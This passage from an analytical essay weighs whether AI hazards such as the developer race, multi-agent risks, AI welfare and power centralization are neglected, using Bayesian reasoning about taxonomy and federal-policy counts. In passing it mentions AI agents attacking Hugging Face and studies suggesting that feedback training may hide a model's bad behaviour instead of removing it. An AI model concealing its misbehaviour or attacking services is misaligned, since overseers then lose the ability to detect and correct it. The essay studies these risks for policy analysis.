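The assumption about doublings matters because it implies diminishing returns. If every euro solved 1% of a problem until €100 had solved all of it, the eleventh euro would do as much good as the fifty-first, and low spending would be no reason to prefer the problem. If the tenth euro solved only a tenth as much as the first, low spending would be a strong reason to prefer it. Returns often diminish because people tend to do the easiest and most useful work first, but whether they do has to be checked for each hazard.

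Some work achieves nothing below a minimum scale. An inspectorate might need €10 million a year before it can inspect any developer. If it has no funding, a €1 million gift would not buy a single inspection, even though the lack of funding makes the inspectorate look like an excellent cause. The donor could estimate how much the gift improves the chance of reaching the full amount. If it raises that chance by five percentage points, and a working inspectorate would prevent €100 million of harm, the gift is worth about €5 million before counting what others would have to pay. The gift would be worthless if nobody else were likely to contribute.

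### How far a low count should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the step from rarely listed to neglected. All the figures here are invented. Suppose that 20% of hazards are neglected, and that 60% of neglected hazards and 40% of the others are rarely listed. A reader learns that a particular hazard is rarely listed:

- odds before: 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25
- strength of the evidence: 60% ÷ 40% = 1.5
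- odds after: 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375
- probability after: 0.375 ÷ 1.375 = 27%

Counting gives the same result. Of 100 hazards, 20 are neglected, and 12 of those are rarely listed. Of the other 80, 32 are rarely listed. That makes 44 rarely listed hazards, of which 12, or 27%, are neglected.

A low count is therefore a reason to look more closely, but the hazard is still probably not neglected. For the count alone to bring the probability of neglect to 50%, a low count would have to be four times as likely for a neglected hazard as for any other. For example, if 60% of neglected hazards were rarely listed, at most 15% of the others could be. A share that low is hard to believe, because a document's purpose, its date and the boundaries between categories can all lower a hazard's coverage whether or not anyone is working on the hazard.

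A low count could even be evidence against neglect. Perhaps authors mostly leave out minor hazards, which are seldom neglected because they need few resources. If 30% of neglected hazards and 40% of the others were rarely listed, a low count would reduce the probability of neglect from 20% to 16%.

A count of federal documents is only partly independent of the taxonomy count, because lawmakers and taxonomy writers follow some of the same debates. If scarcity in federal documents were independent of scarcity in taxonomies and just as informative, it would raise the probability of neglect from 27% to 36%. To the extent that both groups leave out a hazard because it is new, the second count repeats the first, and the probability should stay nearer 27%. Reliable budget data would be more informative than either count. If 80% of neglected hazards and 20% of the others had small budgets relative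 to their importance, learning that a rarely listed hazard had such a budget would raise the probability from 27% to 60%.

### Competitive dynamics

The race between developers has low coverage and a high severity rating from the Delphi panel. Together these suggest neglect, but category boundaries and the number of testing documents explain some of the low coverage.

The federal documents considerably weaken the case for neglect. The AI race appears in a third as many taxonomies as unfair discrimination, but in nearly three times as many federal documents. The people who draft American policy have not overlooked it, whatever the reason taxonomy writers leave it out.

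Only 16% of the federal documents that mention the race set out detailed measures to address it, compared with 43% for discrimination. Some of the documents could also speed up the race, such as a bill to help American companies outpace foreign rivals. Hung and colleagues' rules count a document only if it addresses the risk itself, but a model that finds too much coverage could easily miss that distinction. Reading the 251 documents to separate those that would slow the race from those that would speed it up would be manageable and would improve the evidence a good deal.

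It is also uncertain whether more effort would help, because effort on this hazard depends most on reaching a minimum scale. If one developer delays a release for further tests and its rivals do not, customers may switch to the rivals. An agreement among all the leading developers could achieve much more, but a campaign that persuades half of them might achieve very little. Judging the race neglected requires knowing how much money and staff time go into restraining it, and whether companies keep their safety commitments when a rival is ahead. The best evidence of neglect so far is the shortage of detailed measures, and the 21% coverage adds little to it.

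### Multi-agent risks

The evidence of neglect is stronger for multi-agent risks, at least in American policy. Nine of the 684 federal documents mention them, and one sets out detailed measures. The classification tends to overstate coverage, so the true figures are unlikely to be much higher.

But the hazard's novelty is an obvious explanation for the low counts. The Repository added the category only in 2025, and the federal documents stop in January 2026, six months before AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Work has since appeared elsewhere. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), dated 10 August, is a framework written for the Australian government on deploying agents that operate across organisations. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, which grew out of a 2026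 workshop with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argues that current governance and risk management frameworks are not equipped for risks that arise from a whole system of agents. A foundation devoted to the subject can be expected to take this view, but the federal counts are consistent with it.

The hazard's importance is harder to establish. Hung and colleagues report an expert consensus that several sectors are highly vulnerable to multi-agent risks, but vulnerability means only how badly a sector would suffer. Neither that consensus nor the single attack on Hugging Face shows how likely the harm is.

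More work on multi-agent risks could plausibly help. Hung and colleagues note that the contractual obligations of agents and the responsibility for harm they cause are still underdeveloped, which leaves policymakers uncertain. Basic questions like these often take less work to answer than later refinements, so more research may be especially useful now. Multi-agent risks are therefore the most plausible case of neglect among the four. I would not make a stronger claim without figures for research budgets and for developers' spending on testing groups of agents, because a small field can still be growing as fast as it can find competent people.

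### AI welfare

For AI welfare, the coverage gap is the easiest part to establish. Very few taxonomies list the subject, and no federal document in Hung and colleagues' collection mentions it. Few people who write taxonomies or federal policy are addressing it.

Whether they should depends on how important the hazard is, which the Delphi ratings cannot show. Estimating its importance would require multiplying the probability that some systems can suffer by the number of those systems and the harm done to each. If one person puts the probability at 10% and another at 0.01%, their estimates will differ by a factor of 1,000 even if they agree about everything else. The present effort could be far too small under the first estimate and about right under the second.

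Tractability depends on the kind of effort. A law requiring companies to treat their AI systems well would be hard to apply without an agreed test for sentience, so the absence of such laws may be sensible. Research on how to recognise sentience could be useful now, partly because it would narrow the range of probabilities. A fair judgement of neglect would therefore start with the number of researchers and their funding, which a count of federal documents doesn't measure. Until someone compares those figures with a defensible range for importance, the claim that AI welfare is neglected remains conditional. It follows for people who think AI suffering is fairly likely and that research on it could succeed, but the 3% coverage gives everyone else no reason to agree.

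### Unequal performance across groups

Unequal performance has slightly lower coverage than the AI race, but the count is misleading because merging that category with unfair discrimination removes the apparent gap.

Federal documents provide a useful check because the team coded them differently. The Repository's reviewers filed each entry under a single subdomain, while the language model scored each federal document on all 24, so a bill about biased software could count for both discrimination and unequal performance. Under that method, 87 documents mention discrimination and 84 mention unequal performance, with 37 and 32 respectively containing detailed measures. The large difference in taxonomies probably results from how people filed the entries.

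The incident reports provide clear evidence of current harm, and a developer can respond by measuring a system's accuracy for each group separately, collecting more data where it performs badly, and measuring again. These are reasons to expect further work to help, but they do not show that too little is happening already. General laws against discrimination, which fall outside the archive, may apply to many such systems. To show neglect, one would need to know how many developers carry out these checks, how often they fix what they find, and which groups or languages they leave out. Someone could make a good case that particular languages are neglected, but the case for the category as a whole is the weakest of the four.

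### Widely listed hazards that lack effort

Searching only the bottom of the coverage table also misses hazards that many taxonomies list but few people do much about. Power centralization, for example, has above-average coverage (41%), so this search would not find it. The Delphi panel ranked it near the top for both severity and concern, yet only 21 of the 684 federal documents mention it, and just one sets out detailed measures.

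On these figures, power centralization looks more neglected in federal AI policy than the race does, although its coverage is twice as high. The main reason to doubt this is competition law, which can restrain a dominant company without mentioning AI and so would not appear in the archive. The pattern is similar for AI systems that pursue their own goals, with 49% coverage and 38 federal documents. Much of the relevant work on that hazard is technical, so research budgets and developers' tests are better places to look for it than legislation.

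Work on a hazard can also fail to reduce it. Popchanovska and colleagues cite studies that argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback may hide bad behaviour instead of removing it, creating a false sense of safety. If those studies are right, a hazard could appear in half of all taxonomies, have a widely used remedy, and remain almost as dangerous as before.

Laws can have the same weakness. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 laws, standards and other governance instruments on how they address 29 types of risk. A score of 0 meant the instrument did not address the risk, and 3 meant it included both provisions and a way to enforce them. The average was 0.64, and Franklin found almost no enforcement mechanisms. These are one person's judgements, but they agree with Hung and colleagues' finding that most documents that mention a hazard give it no more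 than a few sentences.

*Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* calls for measures of what governance achieves. It compares them with the international Basel Accords, which turn the aim of safe banks into capital requirements that auditors can check. Its suggestions for AI include how quickly regulators investigate, whether they have enough staff, and how many incidents occur per hour of use. For unfair discrimination, which has the highest coverage, measures of this kind would show how many biased systems regulators had found and how many of those the companies had fixed.
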